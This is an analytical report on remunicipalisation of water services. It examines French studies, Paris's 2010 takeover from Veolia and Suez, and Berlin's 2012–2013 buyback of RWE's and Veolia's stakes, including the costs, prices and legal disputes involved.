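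Retained capacity seems to matter more than money, as far as the municipality's part of the water price reflects that capacity. Mayol and Saussier's coefficient implies that if a French municipality had a 10% chance of taking over at renewal, that chance would fall to about 0.5% if the private share of the price were ten percentage points higher. The effect is so large that its exact size is doubtful, but its direction is clear.

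They also find that a municipality was more likely to take over if many other water services in its *département* (the French equivalent of a county) were already public. Neighbours can lend staff, recommend software or show that it can be done. But the estimate doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a shared political outlook or easy local geology, which might produce the same pattern.

Cooperation between municipalities can help or hinder a return to public management. A later study by the same two researchers, which Albalate and colleagues summarise, covers French water services from 2009 to 2021. Municipal associations with a broad political role were more likely than single municipalities to take over their water service. Syndicates, which municipalities set up voluntarily to manage one service, were less likely to do so. Pooling resources is evidently not enough, and a body with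 one task and several member councils may find it harder to agree on a major change.

American local governments' experience with computing suggests that a public body can also build capacity after it has delegated. Clifton and colleagues describe how municipalities relied heavily on contractors for information technology in the 1990s and moved the work in-house once they had enough capacity of their own. *Retaking Control of Local Public Services* warns of the opposite, a decline in capacity after delegation. The difference may be that these governments were hiring for a new function, whereas a city that has contracted out its waterworks has often let its engineers go.

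### What happens to prices

Small French municipalities pay more for water from private operators, but this doesn't mean that returning to public operation would lower the price. Private firms may run the systems that need the most treatment, or the oldest networks, and a public operator would face the same costs. A better test is to compare the change in price after a return with the change over the same period in similar places that kept their operator.

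Porcher made such a comparison for France in a 2012 working paper and found no systematic difference in price between municipalities that had taken back their water services and those that had not changed their arrangements. Paris, which lowered its price after taking over, is therefore not a reliable guide to what other French cities should expect.

A municipality can gain from taking back its water service even if the price doesn't change. French law requires a water service to pay for itself out of its charges, so a municipality that saves money can use it to replace old mains instead of cutting bills. If a return to public management saves €10 per household a year and the town spends all of it on new pipes, the network improves while the price stays the same. A price comparison would also miss the opposite case, in which a new public operator holds its price down by neglecting maintenance.

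In Spain, a 2024 study by Albalate, Bel and three co-authors compared returns with privatisations that happened at the same time. Prices rose less after the returns, but the whole difference came from a few privatisations in which the earlier price had been abnormally low. Without those cases, households paid no less after a return than after a privatisation. A town that has undercharged for water for years will eventually have to raise the price, and its council may well prefer to let a private operator do it.

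Albalate and colleagues, who review the French and Spanish results, also report a study of German energy operators. Stiel (2023) found that the operators' productivity, meaning how much they produce from their staff and other resources, was no lower after a return to public ownership. This is some evidence against the loss of cost discipline that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny predict in their model. But many of the German operators were municipal companies with their own managers and accounts, so the result may not hold for a service that returns to a city department.

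## Paris water: taking over when the contracts expired

Paris ended 25 years of private water distribution on 1 January 2010, the day after its two contracts ran out. The contractors, subsidiaries of Veolia and Suez, the companies that dominate the French water market, served a city of 2.2 million people. The conditions were fairly favourable because the city had known the end date from the start, owned the pipes, and held most of the shares in the company that produced the water. Even so, the transition cost nearly €30m, according to *L'alimentation en eau potable à Paris* (2017) by the regional audit chamber, which examines the accounts of local authorities around Paris. The new public operator also depended on the outgoing firms' software for years.

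Supporters and critics of public water both cite Paris as evidence. In a study commissioned by Barcelona and an association of public operators, Lobina and colleagues call the takeover transformative. In a review published by the British water companies' trade body, KPMG finds little sign that the takeover improved the service. Both sides rely on figures from the audit chamber, which is independent of them, so this section also relies on the chamber where the two sides conflict.

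### A supervisor that the contractors partly owned

Paris had never handed its whole water service to private firms. *La remunicipalisation de l'eau à Paris* (Bauby and Similie, 2013) is a case study that draws on about ten interviews with people who ran or oversaw the service. It dates private involvement in its modern form to 1860, when a company took over the billing. Public employees did nearly everything else until the mid-1980s.

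In December 1984 the city, under Mayor Jacques Chirac, signed two lease contracts for distribution, to run from 1985 to the end of 2009. Générale des Eaux, now Veolia, took the right bank of the Seine, which had about two-thirds of the customers. Lyonnaise des Eaux, now Suez, took the left bank. The city said it wanted a more efficient service and money to renew a neglected network. Bauby and Similie also point to Chirac's close ties with the head of Lyonnaise, Jérôme Monod, his chief of staff when Chirac was prime minister. Having two firms was supposed to let the city compare their performance, but the city awarded both contracts without a tender.

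In 1987 the city moved water production from its own administration to a mixed company called SAGEP. The city held 70% of the shares, and the two distributors held most of the rest. SAGEP also had the job of supervising the distribution contracts for the city, so the contractors partly owned the body that checked their work. Lobina and colleagues add that the contractors' subsidiaries could use inside information when they bid for work SAGEP put out to tender.

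The 1984 contracts let the city demand any information it needed and inspect the firms' accounts on their premises. But by 2001 the city had almost nobody who could use these rights. The new administration that took office that year found only one engineer and one secretary in the municipal services to monitor the whole water service, according to Bauby and Similie.

Auditors began to fill the gap around the same time. In September 2000 the regional audit chamber criticised the distributors' accounts for leaving out the income they earned by holding customers' money. The firms collected various taxes with the water bills and passed them to the Treasury three or four months later. In 2002 Service Public 2000, a consultancy founded by associations of French local authorities, estimated that the firms' prices were 25–30% higher than their costs justified. Lobina and colleagues also describe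 a December 2003 report by the national audit body, which found a growing difference between what customers paid towards future pipe renewal and what the firms spent on it. The firms also gave work to their own subsidiaries without a tender, which moved some of the profit out of the accounts the city saw.

### Seven years of preparation

Bertrand Delanoë, a Socialist, became mayor in March 2001 at the head of a coalition with the Greens and the Communists. He had called for an overhaul of the water service while in opposition, but the leases still had almost nine years to run and the city could not end them without paying penalties. The city used the time to rebuild its own expertise. It created posts for water specialists, and from 2004 it again kept a separate water budget.

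In December 2003 the city renegotiated the contracts and took supervision back from SAGEP. The firms had to produce maintenance plans and annual financial reports for the first time, and they agreed to invest about €163m more by 2009. They also accepted a cut in their profit margin from 6% to 4%, according to Bauby and Similie. They obtained a 9% price rise in return for promising to finish their work on leaks and replace all the meters.

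This deal left some of the old problems in place. The firms could still give work to their subsidiaries without a tender, and until the law changed in 2006 they could keep any renewal money they had not spent by the end of the contract. The deal also created a new problem. It let each firm install its own network for reading meters remotely, and the city did not require the two networks to work together. The agreement that restored the city's supervision therefore also let the contractors build a system that only they could operate.

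Preparations for the end of the leases started in late 2005. Over the next three years the city spent €0.9m on studies, most of it on outside consultants, and €0.3m on planning the new operator. The consultants compared ten combinations of public and private management and examined three in detail. The audit chamber notes that the economic comparison did not clearly favour any of the three. According to Lobina and colleagues, the studies predicted that a single private distributor would make the transition easier but be difficult to supervise in the long run, while a single public operator would make the transition harder but lead to fewer problems later.

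Since the financial case was inconclusive, the decision was largely political. On 5 November 2007, four months before the municipal elections, Delanoë promised not to renew the leases. Bauby and Similie describe the water service as one of the few subjects his three coalition parties could agree on, although some Socialist councillors, senior officials and engineers were reluctant. According to a book that KPMG cites, there was no strong public campaign for the change. Delanoë won, and the council approved the takeover on 24 November 2008. Opposition councillors complained that they had received the studies only two days before the meeting. Two of them went to court, arguing that the city should have held a competition, and lost in May 2010.

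By the time of the vote, the city had spent about seven years rebuilding its ability to supervise the service. The takeover came little more than a year later. Albalate and colleagues' averages cover only the time between the vote and the takeover, so a council that read only those averages might conclude that Paris needed just a year to take back the service.

### What expiry saved

Only distribution returned to the city because its contracts expired. The city ended SAGEP's contract about two years early, after removing the company's private shareholders. In March 2007 the council approved the sale of the two firms' shares to the Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, and the city later bought out all the minority holdings. That left no private owner of SAGEP to claim for lost profits. The new public operator, Eau de Paris, took over production and absorbed SAGEP in May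 2009, then took over distribution in January 2010.

By waiting for the distribution contracts to expire, the city avoided the penalties it would have owed in 2001. It also received most of the network without paying for it because, as the audit chamber explains, the contractors had already written off most of what they had built or renewed.

The meter-reading networks were an expensive exception. François Leblanc, a former deputy director of Eau de Paris, told a parliamentary inquiry into private control of water that Eau de Paris had to buy them at an extremely high book value, which it could not verify, and then pay again to connect them to each other (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Leblanc*, 2021). Book value is an asset's cost minus yearly write-offs, and the firms had installed these networks only a few years before the leases ended, so waiting for the contracts to expire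 did not help much.

### What the contractors kept

The audit chamber found that the handover did not interrupt customers' service. The difficulties were inside the new organisation, and Leblanc described them to the inquiry under oath. He had worked for Générale des Eaux for about 15 years before joining SAGEP in 2003, so he knew both sides. He now advises local authorities on water and favours public operation, so his views on private firms should be treated with caution, but his account of the handover agrees closely with the audit chamber's.

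Leblanc said that the contracts had no adequate reversibility clause, since they did not provide for their own end or for the transfer of the service to somebody else. Bauby and Similie qualify this by noting that the 2003 amendments set some conditions for the end of the contracts. Whatever those conditions covered, they did not give the city software it could run.

The two firms owned the information systems and ran them from their groups' central computer departments or through subcontractors. The audit chamber found that the systems were hard to separate from those the groups used elsewhere, so the firms had no self-contained Paris system to hand over. The firms also used different billing programs, and foreign patents covered part of the software.

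Remote meter reading made this worse. Most of the city's water meters send their readings automatically, and the bills depend on those readings. Each firm had developed its own technology, and the equipment on each bank of the river worked only with that firm's computers and specialist staff. Even if Eau de Paris owned every meter in the city, it could be unable to read them without help. The lack of open systems also limited competition in later tenders, because replacing one supplier's technology on even part of the network would have been very expensive.

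The city knew about the risk. In 2008 it commissioned an audit of the computer systems used for distribution and a review of the staff who might transfer, which identified the main subjects for negotiation. But the leases were due to expire the following year, leaving too little time to build a billing system for the whole city. To avoid the problem, Paris would probably have had to deal with it in 2003, when the firms wanted its permission to install the meter-reading networks.

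The records were also incomplete. Leblanc said that the network inventories generally had gaps and that the firms had not passed on their investment programmes. His colleagues spent time and energy tracking down missing information, and they never obtained some of it. Once the contractors' systems were no longer running, nobody could get the data out of them.

Paris was better placed than most cities to cope with this, because nearly all its water pipes run through sewers and galleries that people can enter. An engineer who doubted the inventory could check it in person. The same gaps would have been much more serious in a city with buried pipes. But even in Paris, an inspection could show where a valve was but not how often it had failed.

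Many of the people who might have known such things did not transfer.

| Outgoing firm | Employees concerned | Joined Eau de Paris | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veolia | 347 | 155 | 45% |
| Suez | 165 | 73 | 44% |
| Total | 512 | 228 | 45% |

Almost all the staff who transferred came without their managers or the support teams that had handled administration and technical planning. A large share of the missing staff had split their time between Paris and other contracts. The audit chamber concluded that Eau de Paris had lost knowledge and skills in important areas. Paris had lost most of the people who did for its water network what the one lost dispatcher did for the imaginary refuse service in the first section.

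The city was able to take over because it had kept capacity in SAGEP and in its own water laboratory, both of which Eau de Paris absorbed. KPMG gives a workforce of 870 in 2010, so only about a quarter of the staff had come from the contractors. Most of the others presumably came from SAGEP and the laboratory. They knew how to find, treat and transport water, but had less experience of distributing it and dealing with customers. Turnover in leadership probably made the transition harder, as seven people ran Eau de Paris between 2010 and the end of 2016.

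Becoming a public body also caused accounting problems. SAGEP had kept its accounts as a private company, and neither its staff nor its software was ready for public accounting rules. Eau de Paris ordered a new system in June 2008, but for several years it paid its suppliers late and owed them interest. Payment times returned to more normal levels only in 2014.

### How long the dependence lasted

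To keep the service running, Eau de Paris gave the two outgoing firms temporary contracts without competition. Leblanc thought the price was probably exorbitant but said the city had no way to check it. Hold-up theory predicts this weak position for a buyer with only one possible supplier. The city had avoided it with the lease by waiting for expiry, but not with the software.

The billing contracts lasted 18 months. According to Bauby and Similie, the public operator did not do all the customer work itself until October 2011, though Lobina and colleagues give July 2011. Its new internal resource-management system was ready in January 2013. But KPMG, citing an annual report by Eau de Paris, says the operator used some of the firms' proprietary software for billing, meter data and maintenance tracking until at least 2015.

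These dates are compatible because an organisation can employ its own billing staff while they use a former contractor's software. Paris took nearly two years to move customer work to its own staff, three years to get its internal system running, and more than five to stop depending on the last of the old software. It is unclear when that last stage ended, but the audit chamber wrote in 2017 that the transition seemed to be over.

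In 2015, Eau de Paris also had a contract with Veolia to install and maintain meters. Public operators buy in many kinds of work, so this doesn't necessarily mean it depended on Veolia. Bauby and Similie put subcontracting at only about 2% of its turnover. The more important question is whether it could have hired another firm, and it may have had few alternatives for any meters tied to one firm's technology.

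### Savings and costs

Lobina and colleagues report that Eau de Paris saved €35m in its first year. They say it did so because it paid no corporation tax, had no shareholders to pay, put all its works and supplies out to tender, and combined production with distribution.

Much of that saving may not be a gain in efficiency. The audit chamber estimated that exemption from corporation tax and local business taxes was worth about €0.10 per cubic metre. Paris distributes some 170 million cubic metres a year, so the exemption would come to about €17m, or half of the reported saving. Water customers benefit from this, but other public budgets lose the same amount. The remaining €18m or so would still have covered the transition costs in less than two years. These costs came to about €13 per resident. (Lobina and colleagues say that they exceeded €30m, whereas the audit chamber says nearly €30m.)

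In July 2011 Eau de Paris cut its price per cubic metre by 8%, from €1.046 to €0.963. Customers also pay a standing charge, which did not change, so the average price for a household using 120 cubic metres a year fell by 6.8%. The inquiry's rapporteur, Olivier Serva, put the loss of revenue at €15m a year.

Over the next few years the operator's finances became tighter. The table leaves out the taxes and levies that it collects for other bodies.

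| €m | 2010 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 63.1 | 75.7 | +20% |
| Maintenance and repairs | 6.4 | 14.5 | +128% |
| Depreciation | 6.8 | 20.0 | +195% |
| All operating costs | 142.4 | 184.4 | +30% |
| Operating revenue | 225.0 | 220.7 | −2% |
| Surplus | 82.6 | 36.3 | −56% |

The loss of discipline that Hart and colleagues' model predicts for public operation explains at most part of the 30% rise in costs, because depreciation and maintenance account for about half of it. Depreciation was unusually low in 2010 because Eau de Paris had inherited assets that the contractors had already written off, and it rose as the operator began to invest. The first year therefore made public operation look cheaper than it would be in the long run.

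Staff costs account for another 30% of the increase. Some of this was a direct result of the takeover, because Eau de Paris had to bring employees from different organisations onto the same pay scales, pensions and benefits. This added between 1.5% and 2.5% a year to the wage bill. Eau de Paris also hired people for support functions, and its workforce grew to 943 in 2012 before falling to 897 in 2016.

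Parisians were using less water, and revenue from water sales fell by 10% in five years. At the end of 2014 the operator calculated that if consumption kept falling and costs rose by 2% a year, by 2020 it would be running at a loss and have more than €200m of debt. The city responded by tightening limits on spending, and cost growth slowed to about 2% in 2015. Debt at that point was €66m, less than in 2011.

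The audit chamber also criticised the city for imposing abnormally high charges on the water service, which paid more than €13m a year, or 7.5 cents per cubic metre, into the city's general budget. For example, from 2010 to 2014 the charge for running pipes under public property was 80 times the limit in new national rules, because the city had set it the day before the limit changed. So some of the money that had previously gone to shareholders went to the city instead of to water customers.

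The accounts make it hard to be more exact. Eau de Paris also runs a separate network of non-drinking water, which the city uses to water parks and clean streets, and it reported the costs of both networks together. The audit chamber asked for separate figures in 2014 and had to ask again in 2017. One of the main arguments for ending the leases had been that the contractors' accounts were opaque.

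### Was the price cut paid for by neglecting the pipes?

In its 2014 audit, the chamber found that Eau de Paris had under-invested by €28m a year between 2010 and 2013. When Serva raised this at the Assemblée nationale, Leblanc said that the outgoing firms had not handed over their investment programmes, so Eau de Paris had to start again with new tenders, and that the change to public accounting delayed invoices even for finished work. He also said that the amount spent was a poor measure because Eau de Paris got more for its money. He said it replaced whole sections of pipe, which would last a hundred years, while the contractors had sometimes replaced only the leaking joints and counted the pipe as renovated.

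Leblanc's explanation is convincing for the first two years, which he mentioned, but the auditors' finding covers four. He also said that new tenders reduced the price of some works by 25–30%. The old prices dated from 1984 and had risen automatically with an index that nobody challenged. Eau de Paris offered smaller and shorter contracts, so more firms could bid. The savings fit the earlier complaints about giving work to subsidiaries, a practice that Lobina and colleagues say could inflate prices by up to 20%. The city might have saved a similar amount with a new lease that required tenders, but it had failed to win that requirement in 2003.

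Eau de Paris replaced about 0.4% of its network a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures KPMG takes from the audit chamber. At that rate, replacing the whole network would take 250 years. The two large suburban networks nearby replaced about 0.5% and 0.8% a year. Cheaper works cannot explain the low rate in Paris, because the rate measures the kilometres of pipe replaced rather than the money spent.

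Lobina and colleagues report that the rate improved from 0.13% in 2010 to 0.85% in 2018, close to a hundred-year cycle. Investment averaged €68m a year from 2010 to 2017 and €77m from 2015 to 2018. The auditors' criticism therefore seems right for the early years. At least part of the delay resulted from the transition, and the €30m figure does not account for it.

The contractors' record before 2010 is harder to judge. KPMG cites a claim by AquaFed, the private water operators' federation, that the contractors renewed or rehabilitated 1,100 kilometres of pipe in 25 years, more than half the network. If so, Eau de Paris had less need to renew pipes quickly. But the total includes rehabilitation, and Leblanc's point about joints suggests that some of this work may not last.

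Leakage figures have a similar problem. KPMG reports that losses fell from 22% in 1985 to 3.5% in 2009, while Lobina and colleagues give about 8% for the first years of public operation and 10% for 2015–2018. Eau de Paris had adopted a stricter way of calculating leaks, which probably explains most of the jump from 3.5% to 8%, since pipes do not deteriorate that fast in a year. The later rise to 10% may be partly real, because the discovery of asbestos in the network interrupted the search for leaks in 2014.

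### Prices in Paris and next door

Lobina and colleagues and KPMG mostly disagree about which figures to compare. Lobina and colleagues contrast a 2.6% fall in the price of water under public operation from 2010 to 2017 with a 174% rise under the private contracts. They give the earlier rise as 6.95% a year, but they get this by dividing 174% by 25 years. The compound rate is about 4% a year. KPMG uses a figure from Suez of 4.5% a year for 1985–2008, which compounds to about 175%. Both reports therefore imply about the same total rise, although their annual figures look very different.

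They disagree about whether the rise was justified. KPMG points out that the contractors were repairing a leaking network and replacing lead pipes. But it also cites a study in which prices in Paris rose by more than 90% between 1991 and 1997, compared with 52% in other large French cities. This comparison and Service Public 2000's finding suggest that customers were paying for some investment and for unusually high profits.

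A comparison with the neighbours over the same years is more informative than one with the past. SEDIF, which Veolia operates, serves more than four million people in the suburbs. SEPG, to the west of the city, has a contract with Suez. *L'alimentation en eau potable à Paris* gives these prices per cubic metre, for a household that uses 120 cubic metres a year:

| 1 January | Paris | SEDIF | SEPG |
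|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €1.225 | €1.734 | €1.628 |
| 2014 | €1.175 | €1.476 | €1.735 |
| 2017 | €1.193 | €1.370 | €1.324 |
| Change, 2010–2017 | −2.6% | −21.0% | −18.7% |

Prices fell much more where private firms stayed. A SEDIF household saved about €44 a year by 2017, and a Parisian household about €4. Paris was still the cheapest of the three, but it had also been the cheapest on 1 January 2010, when it still charged the price inherited from the leases. Its costs are naturally lower because half of its water comes from underground sources and flows to the city by gravity, the network is short for the number of people it serves, and the pipes are easy to reach. The low price in Paris is therefore not evidence for public operation. Nor is the small fall strong evidence against it, because the neighbours had more room to cut.

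The neighbours' price cuts came with new contracts, SEDIF's with Veolia from 2011 and SEPG's with Suez from mid-2015. Renegotiation can save customers a lot of money without any of the difficulties Paris had with staff and software. But the contractors may have offered better terms partly because Paris had shown that a large city could leave. The audit chamber quotes a 2014–2015 investigation by the French competition and consumer directorate into about fifty water contract renewals. The existing operator won about 85% of them, and large rivals sometimes did not bid even when they had the means to. Prices still fell by about 26% for equivalent services, and the directorate thought this was because local authorities could threaten to return to public operation.

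The investigation covered seven regions and does not prove that Paris caused the price cuts in its suburbs. If Paris did contribute to them, the comparison understates what the takeover achieved, because some of the benefit went to customers of SEDIF and SEPG. Those networks would then have gained more from the threat of leaving than Paris did from actually leaving, while Paris alone paid the transition costs.

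## Berlin water: buying out the private partners early

In 1999 Berlin sold 49.9% of its water business to two companies under a contract that allowed no exit before 2028. Unlike Paris, which waited for its contract to run out, Berlin bought the companies out early, in 2012 and 2013, for a total of €1.2bn to €1.3bn. The utility and its staff stayed in place, so the city avoided most of the practical problems of Paris's handover. Berlin's difficulties were mainly legal and financial.

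Much of the detail comes from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Bericht des Sonderausschusses „Wasserverträge“* (2013), the report of a special committee of the city's parliament. The Social Democrats and Christian Democrats, who had a majority on the committee, adopted the report against the votes of the Greens, the Left and the Pirate Party. The two majority parties governed Berlin together in 2012 and had also done so when the city sold the shares. In a dissent attached to the report, the Greens accuse the majority of refusing to examine the contracts properly.

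### A sale to fill a gap in the budget

Schaefer and Warm (2014), in *Berliner Wasserbetriebe (BWB)*, trace the sale to Berlin's money troubles after reunification. The city had to connect the infrastructure of East and West Berlin and take on the employees of the East's public companies. After it sold its two energy companies in 1997 and 1998, politicians thought the water and sewage utility, Berliner Wasserbetriebe (BWB), was the only public company left that could bring in a large sum. BWB had also lost money on many of its more than 20 side ventures, and the city had done little to stop the losses.

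The need for cash ruled out lighter forms of delegation. According to Schaefer and Warm, the government dropped the idea of a management contract because it would have brought in a modest income over many years instead of a lump sum. By selling shares, the city got its money at once but gave up the option of waiting for a contract to expire.

BWB remained a public institution, and the city continued to guarantee its debts. The government placed BWB under a new holding company, in which the city kept 50.1%. The other 49.9% went to a joint company of RWE, a German energy group, and Vivendi, the French group whose water business became Veolia, giving each investor just under a quarter of the holding company.

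### How the minority owners came to run the utility

The city held 50.1% of the votes, but the contract gave the investors the last word in day-to-day management. BWB's management board had four members, two proposed by the city and two by the investors, and the chair had a second vote when the board was tied. A separate committee of three, with one member each from the city, RWE and Vivendi, chose which of the four would be the chair. If the committee could not agree, it decided by simple majority, so the two investors could pick the chair whenever they agreed with each other.

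The city kept some powers to overrule the managers. A member of the city government always chaired BWB's supervisory board and could object to any of its decisions. A decision the chair objected to then went to an assembly of government members. Parliament's research service thought this satisfied the constitutional requirement that public power be accountable to voters. Andreas Musil, a law professor who testified to the committee, called the structure very unattractive but just about acceptable.

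The city made little use of these powers. The Greens' dissent quotes a senior official as saying that the chair had never used the right to object. The holding also had a committee with a city majority that had to approve its instructions to BWB. But from 2003 the same people managed both companies, so they could carry out a decision as BWB's managers without issuing an instruction that needed approval. This kind of supervision depends on officials who know enough to object and are willing to do so, and a city that shares in the profits has less reason to look for problems.

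### A return that a court could not remove

The investors' income depended on how BWB calculated its charges. German utilities may include in their charges a return on the capital they need for the service. The 1999 law on the sale set this return at the average yield of ten-year federal bonds over the previous 20 years, plus two percentage points. Critics called the formula "R+2", where R is the average bond yield. A second clause let BWB keep the savings from efficiency measures for three years before passing them on to customers.

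On 21 October 1999 Berlin's constitutional court struck down both the extra two points and the efficiency clause. It held that they burdened customers out of proportion to the aim of encouraging efficiency. The sale went ahead eight days later because the parties had prepared for this outcome in their June contract.

Under clause 23.7 of that contract, if a court struck down the pricing rules, Berlin had to make up any resulting loss. It first had to look for remedies with the investors, including a change in the law. If it failed to do what it could, it owed the investors' company the lost profit, to be paid from the city's share of BWB's profits and, if that was too little, from the city budget.

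In 2003 the parliament changed the law to require a return of at least R. The city government, called the Senate, set the exact rate each year by comparison with conservative investments. The constitutional court accepted the new law in 2010. For 2011 the minimum was 5.1%, and conservative investments had earned up to 8%. The Senate chose 7.1%, exactly two points above the minimum, and explained that at this rate Berlin would owe the investors nothing.

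Under the contract, the city bore the whole cost of any price cut it decided on, although it held only half the shares. At a 7.1% return, customers pay €71m a year on each €1bn of BWB's capital. If the Senate cut the rate to 5.1%, customers would save €20m a year. With profits shared about equally, the city would lose €10m of its own profit and also have to pay the investors the €10m they lost. Klaus Lederer, a Left member of the committee, complained that Berliners could only choose whether to pay the investors' profits as taxpayers or as water customers.

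The 20-year average made this worse as interest rates fell. The permitted rate rose from 6% in 2004 to 7.77% in 2008, and was still 7.1% in 2011, because the average included the high bond yields of the early 1990s. When asked to justify the extra two points, the finance official Margaretha Sudhof pointed out that Berlin paid about half a point more than the federal government to borrow, but she had no criteria for judging whether the other one and a half points were reasonable.

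Higher charges also benefited the city's budget. The Greens' dissent describes the city and the investors as partners in plundering water customers. That description is partisan, but the city did have an incentive to keep charges high, and buying the rest of the shares would not remove it.

### A referendum on secrecy

The contracts were secret, so the public paid the charges without being able to check what the city had promised. A citizens' group, the Berliner Wassertisch (Berlin Water Table), campaigned for a referendum under a slogan demanding an end to secret contracts and the return of the city's water. The contracts appeared online on 10 November 2010, but the campaigners went ahead with the referendum, and on 13 February 2011 about 666,000 people voted for their law.

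The law required the city to disclose all contracts, resolutions and side agreements with the private shareholders, and the parliament to examine them in public with the help of independent experts. Many of the law's supporters clearly wanted a buyback, but it did not order one. A law of this kind could bind the city but could not make RWE or Veolia accept a particular price for their shares, and only a court could declare the contracts void. The campaigners hoped the parliament's examination would find legal grounds for ending the contracts.

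The parliament set up its special committee in December 2011, nearly ten months after the vote. The official gazette published the contracts in February 2012, and the finance senator (the city's finance minister) confirmed they were complete to the best of his knowledge. Over the following year the committee held 16 public meetings. No senator attended any of them, according to the Greens, and the majority rejected several requests for further expert opinions. The committee had no power over the buyback, which the government negotiated separately and sent to another committee for approval.

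The referendum put pressure on the government, but how much it contributed to the purchase is hard to say. The parties that formed the new government in 2011 made the return of the utility a goal in their coalition agreement, which suggests that the vote had some influence. RWE, unlike Veolia, had also decided to leave the water business, so the city had a willing seller.

### Challenge the contract or buy the shares?

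The campaigners wanted the city to argue in court that the contract was void. A group of lawyers who supported them, the Arbeitskreis unabhängiger Juristen (Working Group of Independent Jurists), argued that clause 23.7 was a guarantee. Berlin's constitution does not let the government give guarantees without a legal basis, and the government had promised the investors an unknown amount for an unlimited time. One of the lawyers, Olav Sydow, put the chance of success at 99%.

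Parliament's research service thought such a case was unlikely to succeed. It argued that the contract's main purpose was to bring private partners into the utility, and that protecting their profits was only one part of it. It also argued that the constitutional rule governs relations between the government and the parliament, so breaking it does not void a contract with an outsider. Musil disagreed with the first point but accepted the second. He believed that the government had acted unconstitutionally but that the contract was probably still valid.

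Sydow's group also argued that the contract was so one-sided that it offended good morals, which can also make a contract void under German law. Sydow said the investors had received nearly €500m more than the city since 1999, even though the city owned most of the shares. The research service replied that, even if parts of the contract were immoral, the law was too unclear in 1999 to assume that both sides had known this.

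There were also procedural obstacles. The contract sent disputes to private arbitration instead of the ordinary courts. The parliament could have brought a case against the government in the constitutional court, but only within six months. The research service thought this period had begun when the city signed the contract in 1999, or at the latest when the contracts appeared online in November 2010. Even counting from the later date, it ended in May 2011, before the committee existed. Sydow's group believed it would begin only when the Senate refused to challenge the contract, which the Senate did in June 2012.

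Jürgen Keßler, a law professor who represented the campaign, explained that German courts do not usually unwind a void company agreement, because nobody can work out who gave what to whom over so many years. Instead, each side may leave at once. Winning would therefore have freed Berlin from waiting until 2028, but the city would still have had to pay for the shares, as in a buyback. Sudhof likewise told the committee that RWE would not have had to write off what it had originally paid.

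Sydow's 99% looks far too high, since even the experts who sympathised with his case were unsure about parts of it. The government had good reasons to prefer a purchase to years of litigation with an uncertain reward, but it is less clear that it had to choose so early. A lawsuit with even a modest chance of success would have worried the investors and might have reduced the price, but the committee's majority showed little interest in developing that threat. A Social Democratic member, Nikolaus Karsten, said he only wanted to know which option would cost the city less in the end.

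### What the shares cost

On 25 October 2012 the parliament approved a price of €618m for RWE's stake. Some accounts give €658m, which presumably includes costs beyond the share price, such as interest, since the city bought the shares with effect from 1 January 2012 but did not sign the agreement until July. Veolia received €590m for its stake in 2013, plus about €54m in further payments.

| €m | Share price | With further payments |
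|---|---|---|
| RWE | 618 | up to 658 |
| Veolia | 590 | about 644 |
| Both | 1,208 | up to about 1,302 |

On either basis, the two companies received similar amounts for stakes of the same size, so comparing RWE's €658m with Veolia's €590m wrongly implies that Veolia accepted a much lower offer.

The first purchase did not free the city from the contract. Berlin took over RWE's half of the investors' joint company and so became Veolia's partner in it. Clause 23.7 remained in force, and the parliament could only ask the government to renegotiate it. Lederer asked whether the government planned to ask Veolia nicely to give up its guaranteed profit. Karsten admitted that the second step was not entirely clear. Veolia could ask for a high price, because the city had already spent €618m and needed Veolia's agreement to get the full benefit. But the price it received gives no obvious sign that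 it did much better than RWE. According to Schaefer and Warm, the purchase of Veolia's share took effect in January 2014 and made the city the sole owner.

A 30-year loan financed the buyback. The plan was to repay it from the profits that had previously gone to the investors, without using the city's general budget. Those profits come from water charges, so it is water customers who pay for the shares. Karsten set out the calculation for RWE's stake, and in euros it comes to roughly the following:

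- **Payout to RWE:** 10% of the purchase price in 2011, or €62m.
- **Interest on a loan:** 2.6%, or €16m a year.
- **Initial repayment:** 2%, or €12m a year.
- **Left over for lower prices:** about €33m a year.

If the annual payment stays at €28m, the loan takes about 32 years to repay, which roughly matches the 30-year term. At 3.5% interest, repayment would take nearly 42 years. The calculation therefore depended on unusually low interest rates. It also depended on BWB continuing to earn as much as it had in 2011, which was doubtful because the federal cartel office had just ordered it to charge less.

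### Did Berlin pay too much?

Critics of the purchase say the city paid RWE in advance for the profit it would have made by staying. They say the price, about €650m, was roughly the profit RWE could have expected over the 16 years left until 2028, which works out at about €41m a year.

The comparison favors the government more than the critics may have intended, because it adds up profits from different years without discounting them. The table shows what 16 years of profits were worth in 2012 at different discount rates. The second column uses the critics' figure and the third uses the 2011 payout that Karsten cited.

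| Discount rate | €41m a year | €62m a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €650m | €989m |
| 2.6% | €526m | €801m |
| 4% | €473m | €720m |
| 7% | €384m | €584m |

Discounted at 2.6%, the government's expected borrowing rate, the profits the critics estimated were worth about €526m. If the city got nothing else for its money, it overpaid by about €90m, or by about €130m if the true cost was €658m. A private company normally expects a higher return than a government pays on its debts. At 7%, RWE would have valued the same profits at €384m, so it should have been willing to sell for much less than it got.

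The result is different with the 2011 payout of €62m a year. At that rate, the stake was worth €584m to a company that wanted a 7% return and €801m to a city that could borrow at 2.6%. The price of €618m was between the two, so both sides could gain. Whether the price was reasonable therefore depends mainly on whether RWE's profits would have stayed near their 2011 level.

RWE's profits would probably have fallen. The average bond yield in the formula was falling, and the cartel office's order would cost the owners about €64m a year. If they bore that in proportion to their shares, RWE would have lost about €16m a year, leaving it with €46m. Discounted at 2.6%, that income would have been worth just under €600m, close to what the city paid.

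These sums leave out two benefits to the city. One is that Berlin would still own the shares after 2028, when it would otherwise presumably have had to pay for them. Using the critics' profit figure, the purchase at least breaks even if the shares would have cost €140m or more in 2028.

The purchase also settled RWE's part of several disputes. Sudhof told the committee that the investors had two arbitration cases under way against the city, one over €340m and one over €60m, and that a third, over the cartel office's order, might add €280m. She put RWE's share of the three at about €335m and considered the city's prospects poor. On the critics' assumptions, the price of €618m would be justified if the city had a little over a one in four chance of losing that €335m. But Sudhof was defending an agreement her ministry had negotiated, so she had reason to stress the risks of rejecting it.

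The price seems defensible but not obviously good. Opposition members asked the government to explain in detail how it had arrived at €618m. Karsten's comparison of a 10% payout with a 2.6% loan did not answer them, because it showed only that the city could afford the repayments. Almost any asset looks cheap if the buyer compares last year's profit with the interest on a loan and assumes the profit will last.

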